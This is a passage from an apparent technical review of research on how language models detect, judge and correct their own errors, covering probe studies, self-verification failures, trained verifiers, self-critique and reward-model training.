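- **Patching:** They copied activations from a correct solution into a new attempt. An even blend of old and new activations reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 65% to zero.

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning it reflects the quality of the reasoning but does not affect it. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. A score that mostly reflects a problem's difficulty will be similar for all 12 solutions, so using it to choose among them will work poorly whether or not the network uses the signal. The revision test shows only that the model rarely does better on a second attempt. Patching replaces much more than the error signal, so it could ruin the output even if the signal mattered.

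Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, controlled for difficulty by using each problem twice. They generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, then made a second version of each in which the result of an earlier step was wrong, for example by one or by a factor of ten. The question was the same in both versions, so probes could not use its difficulty to detect the error. The probes told the two versions apart with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants. They scored above 0.91 on kinds of error left out of their training.

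The same probes scored only 0.47 to 0.53 when the researchers used them to predict whether a planted error would spoil the final answer. The probes had learned to detect whether an error was present, and every case in the second test contained one, so their scores would not be expected to reflect how much damage each error caused. Even without planted errors, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems, so there were few correct answers for an error to spoil.

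Goel and colleagues had some success when, each time the probe flagged an error, they had the model write several continuations and kept the one with the lowest error score. On Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four wrong answers and made no correct ones wrong. Another method rewrote the earlier wrong step. The probe then flagged between 32% and 39% of the corrupted problems, down from nearly all of them, but accuracy did not improve in proportion. Like the RetrySQL experiment, this one tested how well a network detects errors in text it is reading, and a model may be worse at detecting its own errors.

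### When a signal leads to a repair

Diffusion language models let researchers separate finding an error from fixing it. They start with a text full of blanks and fill them in over many passes, so a program can blank out a wrong token and have the model choose again. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tried this on 190 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, using a model trained on worked solutions.

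When the model first chose a digit for a cell, a probe detected wrong choices with an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.732 for the model's confidence in the digit. The probe also ranked wrong cells above right ones within the same puzzle, so it did more than detect hard puzzles.

The researchers then used the answer key to blank out every wrong cell in 77 failed puzzles. The model repaired only six. When they blanked out a single wrong cell and kept the rest of the text, the model still gave the same wrong digit an average probability of 0.869. The surrounding text, including the reasoning, still supported the mistake. Erasing part of the reasoning as well raised the number of repairs to 13.

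Even perfect detection would therefore have helped little, because the model kept producing the same wrong digits. Oh and colleagues got better results with a trained verifier that shares the generator's weights and has the model rewrite whole blocks of text. This method raised average accuracy on five maths and programming tests from 35.3% to 43.4%.

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari had much more success acting on a hidden signal in *Legible Failures* (2026). They gave models eight pairs of a noun and an action word, followed by 64 random tokens, then asked for the action word paired with one of the nouns. They drew new random pairs for each trial, so the models couldn't have memorised them during training. This answers an objection by Cheang and colleagues, whom they cite, that probes mostly track the recall of memorised facts.

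When a model gave the wrong word, a probe trained to identify the right one succeeded about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight words in the list. Its accuracy ranged from below the guessing rate in the weakest models to 65% in OPT-1.3B. When only the noun in the request changed and the list stayed the same, the probe's answer generally changed to match.

This probe proposes its own answer instead of scoring a candidate, but comparing its answer with the model's gives an error signal. The signal's AUROC was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence. It was only 0.025 higher than that of entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers, and the confidence interval for that difference included zero. Much of the information about errors was therefore already in the model's output.

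Ravulapalli and colleagues then pushed the activations away from the word the model was about to give and towards the word the probe had found. Accuracy rose on all eight models they tried, by 16.8 points on average, with Pythia-1.4B going from 32% to 75%. Pushing equally hard in a random direction corrected far fewer answers.

A second run of the same procedure, with the push in a fixed place, repaired at most 19% of the wrong answers from four small models outside the Pythia family. Using the correct answer as the target repaired at most 38%, so the problem for these models was the location of the push. The signal was also much weaker when a later instruction replaced one of the pairs. This resembles the behavior of the models that learned a new fact and then accepted both the new answer and the old one.

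### Present and used

A network uses an evaluator if the evaluator's score affects what the network does next. None of the probe scores can show this. The intervention on word pairs comes closest, because it shows that changing the activations can correct the answer. But the researchers supplied the probe, decided to intervene and made the change. When the model failed on its own, the information was often present in its activations but did not determine its output.

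The small network that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on true and false pairs used its error signal to rely less on memorised facts after a false pair. The maths models in Ye and colleagues probably use theirs too, since tracking which quantities are ready to compute would help them choose the next step. But the signal has little use once a model has named the wrong quantity, because the model can't delete the name and no solution in its training data showed what to do after a mistake.

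Ye and colleagues therefore trained new models on solutions with deliberate mistakes. Up to half the steps began with a quantity that was not yet ready to be computed, followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the right quantity. The total training text was no longer than before, so these models saw fewer problems. On the problems where retrying with the probe had reached 80%, accuracy rose from 78% to 95%. The researchers did not examine how the new models' activations led to corrections, so the models may be using the signal the probe found or a different one.

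Teaching a model to correct mistakes after it had already trained on error-free solutions was much harder. A tiny change to the input layer had been enough to detect mistakes. For correction, the researchers first tried LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones fixed. It did not improve accuracy much, even with plenty of examples of mistakes and corrections, and the smallest versions were less accurate than the model without extra training.

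The database study found the same. OpenCoder answered 54.7% of questions correctly after further training on error-free reasoning, and 58.7% when the reasoning included corrected mistakes and training updated all the weights. With LoRA, it reached at most 50.1%. In the maths models, training all the weights also worked, but it took as much additional text as the original pre-training.

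## When models judge worse than they produce

Two papers questioned the common assumption that a model can judge answers at least as well as it can produce them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared how well each of 14 models judged answers with how well it produced them.

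West and colleagues used two tests. In the selective test, a model wrote a response to a task and took a multiple-choice version of the same task. In the interrogative test, it wrote a text and then answered questions about it. GPT-4, for example, wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentions only one design being sketched.

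For the selective test, crowdworkers graded the models' responses and human-written reference responses to the same tasks. Crowdworkers also took the multiple-choice version. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one model beat people at producing responses but did worse than people at choosing them. Both models did so on seven of those sets.

This finding is about models compared with people. The hypothesis was that a person who writes as well as a model would judge better than the model does. That can be true even if the model judges better than it writes. Judging was ahead in the image part of the study, where models that matched pictures to captions were right more often than Midjourney, the image generator, was at drawing what a caption described.

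The two language scores also follow different standards, since a written response only had to be acceptable to graders, while a multiple-choice answer had to match the single reference response. The researchers did not measure a human baseline for producing and judging the same text in the interrogative test, because they assumed people could answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly.

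The more durable result is that GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the other summaries were off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. Random guessing would have done better than 19% if the test had five options or fewer. People were accurate on both versions.

### What *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* measured

Jiang and colleagues had each model write several answers to a question. The score of a randomly chosen answer measured how well the model produced answers. They then showed the model all its answers, had it pick the best one, and used the score of that pick to measure judging:

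DG-DIFF = score of the chosen answer − score of a random answer

This is a selection gain with a filter that keeps only one answer. The tests covered 14 models on school maths, trivia, questions that invite popular misconceptions, and following instructions, for a total of 56 combinations of model and task.

The researchers report that in 54 of the 56 comparisons, the data did not show judging to be better than producing. To count judging as better, they required a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a gain at least as large as the observed one if judging gave no real advantage. One caption in the paper reverses this rule and puts 54 of the 56 values below 0.05, but the results table has only two values that low, both on trivia, for LLaMA-2 70B and GPT-3.5. One cell in the table is empty because GPT-4 graded the instruction-following test and the researchers did not want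 it to grade itself, so the correct count is 53 of 55.

A lack of evidence that choosing improves scores is not evidence that it lowers them. Choosing raised the score in 28 of the 55 results, lowered it in 25 and left it unchanged in two. The average change on trivia was −1.0 points, but it would be +0.2 without LLaMA-2 7B, which fell from 37.1% to 20.2%.

The set-up also left little room for a gain. The researchers sampled only fairly probable answers, so a model's answers to one question were probably often all right or all wrong. When a model's choice was unreadable, they gave the model the score of its worst answer. They say this happened less than 5% of the time for most models, so it can account for only small losses.

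Jiang and colleagues also noticed that the gain grew with the strength of the model. For the four strongest models (two versions of LLaMA-3 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), choosing raised the score in 14 of 15 results, though by small amounts. Two models from Google's Flan family, which learned to fill in missing text instead of only predicting the next token, gained four to six points on trivia and on the misconception questions. Their training method may explain this gain, but Jiang and colleagues caution that the training data differed as well.

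### What later work changed

Later studies found more cases in which judging helps, partly because they used stronger models and better tests. For example, many of the models that Song and colleagues tested improved by filtering. Davidson and colleagues point to evidence that a model can prefer a stronger model's answers to its own without being able to match them.

The type of judging also matters. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compared three tasks on university-level questions and maths problems. Picking the right answer from a list was much easier than answering the question or judging a single answer. Models judged a single answer about as accurately as they produced one, and smaller models were worse at judging. A multiple-choice test like the one in the Oasis example may therefore overstate how well a model would judge an answer with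 nothing to compare it to.

By August 2026, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) could describe the usual finding in the literature as verification being easier than generation, so the early papers were too pessimistic about models in general. The paper also reports an exception, in which having the same model sample outputs and then check them once did not repair its mistakes. Experiments since those early papers have identified several circumstances in which judging fails.

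### Errors that the producer and the judge share

A model that judges its own answer may repeat the mistake that produced it. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in six open models that read both images and text, using five sets of medical-image questions, such as which side of the body shows a finding.

Each model answered the questions and then judged its own answers in a new session. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers and about 84% of their correct ones, going by the balanced accuracies that Jin and colleagues report for the 84% figure. Acceptance therefore raised the odds that an answer was correct by a factor of only about 1.2.

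A model that accepts almost anything would also accept its own mistakes, so in a further test every model judged wrong answers from all six models, without being told which model had written them. The statistical analysis adjusted for how readily each judge accepted answers and how plausible each model's mistakes were. All six models were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, with odds ratios between 2.32 and 8.53.

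An odds ratio compares two probabilities by dividing the odds of one by the odds of the other. Suppose a model accepts 60% of the wrong answers that other models write, so the odds of acceptance are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.32 raises these odds to about 3.5, an acceptance rate of 78%. An odds ratio of 8.53 raises them to about 12.8, an acceptance rate of 93%.

This could happen without the models recognising and favouring their own writing. A model's own wrong answers all come from questions it got wrong, but some of the other models' wrong answers come from questions it can answer. A model that judges by working out the answer again would therefore reject many of the others' mistakes and repeat its own.

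Two further experiments support this explanation. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time, so hiding the answer did little to remove the mistake. When the researchers swapped each image for a similar one from the same set, about 66% of the wrong acceptances and 70% of the correct ones did not change. Many verdicts therefore did not depend on the details of the image.

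The errors also persisted when the verdicts served as feedback. After five rounds of judging and revising, between 67% and 96% of the answers that were wrong at the start were still wrong but had been accepted, depending on the set of questions. Only 1.5% to 5.9% had become correct. Overall accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

Jin and colleagues got better verdicts by changing the task. In their method, MirageCheck, the model answers the question again without seeing the candidate answer, then uses any disagreement to identify the visual detail that would settle the question. A new session checks the image for only that detail, and a final session decides which answer the detail supports. With this method, the models accepted about 62% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, so acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by about 1.6. The method made little difference on the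 hardest set of questions, where balanced accuracy stayed near 52%.

Medical images are probably an unfavourable case. Five of the models accepted wrong answers at rates 22 to 34 points higher on medical questions than on general ones. Checking an answer about an image also offers no obvious shortcut, because to check which lung has a shadow, a model has to look at the lungs again.

### Checking only the most obvious requirement

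An answer is wrong if any part of it is wrong, so a judge can reject it after finding one fault but must check every part before safely accepting it. A judge that stops early will mostly err by accepting wrong answers.

*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models stop checking early when they compare a scientific claim with evidence. Suppose a claim states that a drug lowered blood pressure, and did so more in older patients. The trial report may state the first part in a single sentence, while checking the second requires comparing two results. A judge that checks only the more obvious first part would accept the claim whenever that part is true.

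Standard tests can't detect this habit because their false claims contain an obvious error, such as a changed number. Liu and colleagues wrote false claims in which the obvious part was true and the error was in how several facts fit together. They used clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts, with about 200 claims of each type from each source.

All eight commercial models caught fewer of the new false claims than of the standard ones on all three sources. The drop ranged from 2 to 27 points. The table gives the chart results for four of the models.

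| Model | True claims accepted | Standard false claims rejected | New false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| o4-mini | 78.9% | 87.8% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 75.6% | 87.3% | 60.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 94.8% | 83.1% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look like much better judges of the new claims, but they also reject nearly half of the true ones. The average of the first and last columns is between 68% and 72% for all four models, so they seem to differ mostly in how readily they accept a claim.

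Prompting had a similar effect. The researchers gave Gemini 3.0 Flash instructions that ranged from accepting anything the evidence did not contradict to listing every part of a claim and accepting the claim only if the evidence supported each part. With stricter instructions, it caught more of the new false claims but also rejected more true ones. Its results fell along a single curve, as did those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ordinary instructions. The instructions changed how much evidence the model required, but not how well it told true claims from false ones.

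The difficulty seems to be combining facts. Giving the models a list of the relevant facts did not consistently help, but they did better when the researchers also explained how the facts were related.

In these experiments, models judged claims that someone else supplied. Liu and colleagues ran only a small test of a model judging its own work, in which GPT-4o-mini checked its answers to 200 competition maths problems and 200 graduate-level science questions. They counted a rejection as valid if the answer was wrong and the model identified the actual mistake. Only about a quarter of the model's rejections were valid, and stricter instructions raised that share by two to three percentage points.

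A model that checks only the most obvious requirements may miss more mistakes when it judges its own answers. Suppose an answer has to meet ten requirements and the model checks three. If the answer breaks one requirement at random, the model catches the mistake 30% of the time. But a competent model usually meets the obvious requirements when it writes the answer, so its mistakes will be concentrated among the seven it doesn't check.

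### Better producers make errors that are harder to catch

That reasoning suggests that a model's errors become harder to find as the model improves. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 14 open models and GPT-4o on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model wrote 64 answers to every problem and judged a sample of the answers from all 15 models, writing out its reasoning before each verdict.

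Strong models tend to get only the hard problems wrong, so their errors could be harder to catch merely because the problems are harder. To control for this, the researchers compared errors only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

Errors from stronger models were still much harder to catch. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers that Llama-3.1-8B wrote, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The same pattern held for almost every judge and in all three subjects. Judges accepted correct answers at a high rate, which rose slightly with the strength of the producer.

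The change in rejection greatly affects filtering. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both producers, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 2.8 for the weaker producer and by less than 1.1 for the stronger one.

The researchers' examples suggest a reason. Weak models often contradict themselves, and a judge can notice the contradictions. A strong model may miss a case early in a solution and then reason consistently from there, so each later step looks right.

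On harder problems, judges rejected more correct answers but did not become consistently worse at catching wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a judge often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the one given, so it rejects a correct answer when its own is wrong.

Better problem-solvers were better judges on average, and this advantage was steady on problems of medium difficulty. But on hard maths problems, the average of the rates at which judges accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones levelled off at about 65%, however good they were at solving problems. On hard reasoning problems, judges did worse than chance.

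Filtering therefore helped weak and medium producers most. On mathematics problems that models solved 70% to 80% of the time, filtering with GPT-4o as the judge cut Gemma-2 27B's lead over Gemma-2 9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. The strongest producers gained little. Zhou and colleagues found that replacing a 7-billion-parameter judge with GPT-4o made little difference for these producers, because neither judge caught many of their errors.

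Most of these judges were general models from 2024 and 2025, not trained specifically to judge. The study also mostly pairs different models, so it does not show whether a model's judging improves as fast as its own producing. That depends on whether its ability to catch errors grows faster than the errors become harder to catch.

### Judging proofs at the frontier

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested that question on difficult mathematics in *Hard2Verify*. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent competition problems, including some from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians then spent more than 500 hours grading every step of 200 solutions. They marked 1,080 of the 1,860 steps (58%) correct.

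Each of the three models then judged the steps of its own solutions. On most problems, each model judged a larger share of the steps accurately than it had gotten right. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that a verifier need not be as capable as the model it checks.

But Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching the errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. Claude Sonnet 4 caught fewer than half of all errors. These findings are compatible because judging accuracy counts verdicts on correct steps as well as on wrong ones. A model that accepts every step is right exactly as often as the steps are, so its judging accuracy equals its accuracy at producing them. From there,

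judging accuracy − producing accuracy = share of steps that are wrong and rejected − share that are correct and rejected

A model can therefore gain overall by catching a few errors, as long as it rejects even fewer correct steps. The table shows the acceptance and rejection rates for steps from all three producers. The last column is calculated from those rates and the 58% of steps that were correct.

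| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | All verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 61.4% |

Llama-3.3 70B misses nine out of ten errors, yet its verdicts are correct more often than the steps it judges are. It would still be of little use for filtering, because the odds that a step is correct are only 1.1 times higher once the model accepts it, compared with 4.4 times for GPT-5.

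The grading rules also favour judging in this comparison. A step counts as wrong if it depends on an earlier wrong step, even if its own reasoning is sound. Suppose a solution has ten steps, with an error in the fourth that all the later steps depend on. The producer gets 30% of the steps right. A judge that finds the error can mark the later steps wrong without examining them and get all ten verdicts right.

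Finding the first error in a flawed solution is a harder test. GPT-5 found it 62.7% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 26.0%.

Gemini may have trouble with its own errors because they are harder to find, as Zhou and colleagues' results would predict for a strong producer, rather than because of shared mistakes. GPT-5 also caught fewer errors in Gemini's solutions than in Claude's or its own. With only three producers, the data can't separate the two explanations as Jin and colleagues did with six. Gemini did accept more of its own correct steps (92.9%) than of GPT-5's (85.1%), which suggests that it finds its own reasoning easier to follow, whether or not that reasoning is correct.

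### When the sign turns negative

Whether the gap is negative depends on what the comparison counts. If it compares the accuracy of verdicts with the accuracy of answers, judging falls behind when the judge rejects more correct answers than wrong ones. For a model that accepts a share a of its correct answers and a share b of its wrong ones, this happens when the share of its answers that are correct is higher than

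(1 − b) / [(1 − b) + (1 − a)]

The rates in the table above give a threshold of 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 93% for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 catches far fewer errors, but its threshold is 95% because it almost never rejects a correct step. The share of correct steps in the competition solutions was well below all three thresholds, so judging was more accurate than producing.

The threshold drops when errors are hard to catch. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 68% of wrong ones is less accurate than the producer when the producer is right more than 87% of the time. If the judge rejects only 17% of wrong answers, the threshold is 63%. By this measure, the gap is negative when a strong producer makes well-hidden errors and the judge wrongly rejects some correct answers.

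Selection gain is negative only when the judge accepts wrong answers more readily than correct ones. Some small models do this, and a capable model can too if it judges by solving the problem again.

Suppose a model answers one question correctly 70% of the time, makes one common mistake 20% of the time, and spreads the remaining 10% over many other answers. It judges a candidate answer by solving the problem again and accepting the candidate if the two answers match. It then accepts the correct answer 70% of the time and the common mistake 20% of the time, so keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy on this question from 70% to about 92%.

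On another question, the correct answer comes up 20% of the time and the common mistake 70%. The judge accepts the mistake more often than the correct answer, so filtering lowers accuracy from 20% to about 8%. Judging in this way favours whatever answer the model gives most often, so it improves accuracy on a set of questions if that answer is usually correct and lowers it if that answer is usually wrong. This could be why Zhou and colleagues' judges did worse than chance on hard reasoning problems.

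A judge can avoid this by checking something other than what the producer worked out. When Jin and colleagues had models look only for the visual detail that separated two rival answers, the check overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers the models had accepted and 12.1% of the correct ones.

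## Trained verifiers, self-critique and what each skill teaches the other

Most of the judges in the previous section were general models that researchers asked for a verdict, but developers can also train a model to judge. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues described the usual method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021).

### Fitting a scorer to marked answers

Cobbe and colleagues started with 7,500 school maths problems from a collection that Song and colleagues later used in their tests. They fine-tuned a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on worked solutions. This generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a program marked each solution right if its final answer matched the known one. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-3 to predict these marks from the problem and the solution.

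To answer a new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions and the system returns the one the verifier scores highest, a method called best-of-N selection (here, N = 100). Nobody grades the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as correct.

When trained on the full set of problems, a generator and a verifier with 6 billion weights each did slightly better together than a fine-tuned model with 175 billion weights that answered once. The smaller system does more computation per problem because it writes 100 solutions. With only a few training problems, the verifier didn't help. Cobbe and colleagues think this is because it memorised the right answers faster than it learned what correct reasoning looks like.

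Their best verifier gave a score after every token instead of only at the end of the solution. At each token, it was trained to predict whether the whole solution would turn out right, so it learned to estimate how often the generator reaches a correct answer from that point. This is easier than deciding whether a correct ending exists, which for a half-built Hamiltonian cycle is as hard as finding a complete one. A search needs the same kind of estimate to evaluate unfinished options.

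The verifier may not have checked the solutions very thoroughly. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and Cobbe and colleagues suggest that verifiers often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics". Accuracy rose until the generator wrote about 400 solutions per problem, then fell. Generating more solutions produces more correct ones, but it also makes it more likely that the verifier will give a wrong one the highest score. If one solution in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any correct one, at least one such solution will appear in about 10% of batches of 100, 33% of batches of 400 and 96% of batches of 3,200.

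### Saying what is wrong

A score doesn't show what is wrong with an answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to write critiques, mainly of summaries. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game.

Reviewers found the planted flaw in deliberately misleading summaries 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. Larger models also wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault.

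Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether the models could state all the flaws they could detect. Verdicts and critiques are different kinds of output, so the researchers measured both by how well they picked the better of two answers:

- **Generation** is the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discrimination** is the quality of the answer chosen when the model writes two and keeps the one it thinks less likely to be flawed.
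- **Critique** is the quality of the answer chosen when the model criticises both, a person rates how serious each valid criticism is, and the answer with the milder criticism wins.

The gaps between discrimination and generation and between critique and generation are the gains from using discrimination or critique to choose between two candidate answers. Both gaps were positive except where a model couldn't do the task at all. Whether discrimination or critique gave the larger gain varied by task. For the artificial tasks, a program replaced the human rater.

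| Task | What a critique has to name | Better at choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising part of a text | A flaw in the summary | Discrimination |
| 3-SAT: making every clause of a logical formula true | A clause that is false | Discrimination |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critique |
| Reading comprehension | A wrongly answered question and its right answer | Critique |

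On summaries, the gap between discrimination and critique stayed about the same as models grew. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they can't or don't put into critiques.

The measure has biases in both directions. A model can guess when it writes a critique, because the rater discards invalid criticisms. On addition, it can name a digit as wrong without being sure that the sum is wrong, which probably helps its critique score. A model can also tell better answers from worse ones without detecting a flaw. Saunders and colleagues point out that it might recognise a particular human writer's style and have learned that this writer's summaries tend to be worse. So some of the knowledge that seemed to be missing from the models' critiques of summaries may not have been knowledge of flaws.

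Critiques helped the largest models revise their own summaries, but only when a model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Having the model write several revisions without critiques and keep the best seemed to work at least as well.

### Reasoning before the verdict

In later work, the verifier itself wrote critiques to reach a verdict. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as its score. This alone worked about as well as the kind of verifier that Cobbe and colleagues built, or slightly better. Having the verifier write out its reasoning first helped more. It wrote 32 separate critiques of each candidate, and the final score was the average probability of "Yes" after them.

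In one problem, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix at $10 and two other services that cost $10 each, discounted 20% for buying them together. A candidate solution applied the discount to one $10 service instead of two and concluded that Tim saves $42, but the correct answer is $34. An ordinary verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The reasoning verifier worked out the price of the two services, found that the solution had a different figure and gave it 0.0015.

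To get good critiques for training this verifier, Zhang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write them and kept those that ended in the right verdict. That filter alone is weak, since a worthless critique still reaches the right verdict half the time. So they showed Gemini a correct solution while it wrote, but did not show it to the verifier during training.

With 16 candidate solutions per problem, the reasoning verifier raised Gemini's accuracy on school maths from 73% to 93.4%. On much harder competition problems, with 32 candidates, it raised accuracy from 28% to 44.6%, although it had been trained only on school maths. It needed about five candidates to match an ordinary verifier with 32. But it wrote 32 critiques of each candidate, or 160 for five candidates, so using fewer solutions did not reduce the total computation.

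These results don't show that models now state the flaws they detect. Zhang and colleagues scored the verdicts, and a critique can point to the wrong step and still reach the right verdict. In Liu and colleagues' small test, described in the previous section, most of GPT-4o-mini's rejections did not identify a real mistake, though a model trained as a verifier might do better.

### Training on verdicts alone

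The same weights can be used to produce and judge answers, so training one skill may improve the other. Cobbe and colleagues found some transfer from producing to judging, since their verifier improved when they also kept training it to predict the text of solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* tested transfer in both directions with three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

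The researchers trained two copies of each model with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps on the same maths problems. One copy was rewarded for correct answers. The other also wrote answers, but was rewarded only for judging them correctly. A program checked the second copy's answers against the key, dropped any problem on which all of them were wrong, and gave that copy equal numbers of right and wrong answers to judge.

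The table shows average accuracy on six maths tests, and how often each model gave the right verdict on solutions written by another model.

| Model size (weights) | Answers right, trained on answers | Answers right, trained on verdicts | Verdicts right, untrained | Verdicts right, trained on answers | Verdicts right, trained on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
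| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training only on verdicts produced about as many right answers as training on answers. Transfer from answers to verdicts failed in the two smaller models, but in the largest, training on answers improved verdicts by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training on verdicts. The researchers describe this transfer as a failure, but it may fail only in small models, and the study includes none larger than 7 billion parameters.

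The equal accuracy on answers is also less impressive than it looks, because training on answers achieved little. When the smallest model takes a majority vote over many attempts on four of the tests, the untrained version averages 23.1%, the copy trained on answers 23.4% and the copy trained on verdicts 25.1%. One of these tests has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves its score by 3.3 points, and the lead of the copy trained on verdicts could partly be noise.

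The largest model's results also varied between tests, which the averages don't show. Training on verdicts scored two to four points higher than training on answers on three of the six tests, but about six points lower on two others. The clearest difference was in length. The 7-billion-weight copy trained on verdicts used an average of 1,152 tokens per problem, while the one trained on answers used 4,458.

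Learning to judge answers may help a model produce them because, in mathematics, judging often includes answering. The model writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and one way to judge a solution is to solve the problem and compare. Rewarding correct verdicts then also rewards correct problem-solving. This would explain why the transfer was weaker in the other direction, since a model can learn to solve problems without practising how to find faults in other solutions. It would also mean the result might not carry over to factual questions, where a model can't work out a name it doesn't remember.

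The researchers more directly tested the 7-billion-weight models' ability to find faults by giving them partly finished solutions containing planted mistakes. The model trained to judge answers reached the right answer more often than the untrained model, while the one trained to produce answers barely improved. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the highest average accuracy on the six tests, 22.7% at 1.5 billion weights and 40.3% at 7 billion.

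### Why a verifier can be easier to learn

Developers who have pairs of answers, and a record of which one people preferred, can train a model directly to give the preferred answers more probability. More often they first train a reward model on the pairs, have the language model write new answers, and train it on the reward model's scores. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why the longer route works better, even though the reward model learns only from the pairs and so can't add information they don't contain.

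In both routes, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The direct route uses the logarithm of the model's own probability for an answer as its score r. The longer route fits r separately, then looks for a model that gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r). If the separate scorer can represent exactly the same scores as the language model, the best r is again a log-probability, log π. Since exp(log π) = π, both routes end at the same model. Swamy and colleagues prove this for perfect training without a reference model, and prove a similar result with a reference model under further assumptions.

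Real training doesn't behave this way. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise texts by both routes, with the same data, starting point and training algorithm. The reward model was the language model with one extra layer. With GPT-4o as the judge, summaries from the longer route led by 10 to 12 points at every amount of preference data tested.

They considered several rival explanations, some from earlier research and some of their own:

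- **Fresh answers are more informative.** The language model trains on answers it has just written. But the reward model that scores them learned from the old pairs, so the scores contain no new human judgements.
- **The direct route strays too far from the starting model.** Both routes used the same penalty for straying, and the lead remained.
- **More examples make training easier.** Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of texts for which the model wrote summaries, and the results barely changed.
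- **Reward models benefit from more varied data.** A second round of training with the reward model still helped when all the pairs came from a single model.
- **Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers.** They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which this explanation leaves unexplained.

Swamy and colleagues propose that the reward model is simpler to learn than the generator. Training tends to find simple functions first, so with limited data it finds a good reward model sooner than a good generator. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among the generators that are best according to some simple reward model.

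The difference comes from having to choose words one at a time. A scorer reads a finished text and gives it r. A generator choosing its next word has to take account of every way the text could continue:

value of a word = log Σ exp(r(finished text))

where the sum covers every finished text that begins with the words so far followed by that word. A simple r can therefore produce a very complicated generator. The direct route has to fit these word-by-word values from the start, so in their view it faces the full difficulty of learning to generate. Razin and colleagues' Hamiltonian-cycle experiment limits that last claim, because there a model's token probabilities learned to rank routes almost perfectly while the model still couldn't write a correct one.

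Swamy and colleagues tested their explanation by removing the difference in difficulty. With two-word summaries, which need little planning, the longer route beat the direct one by only about 1 point. They also scored summaries by how many of their words appear, in order, in a particular human-written summary. A verifier has to know the human summary to apply this rule, and a generator that knew it could copy it. Under this rule, the longer route's advantage disappeared.

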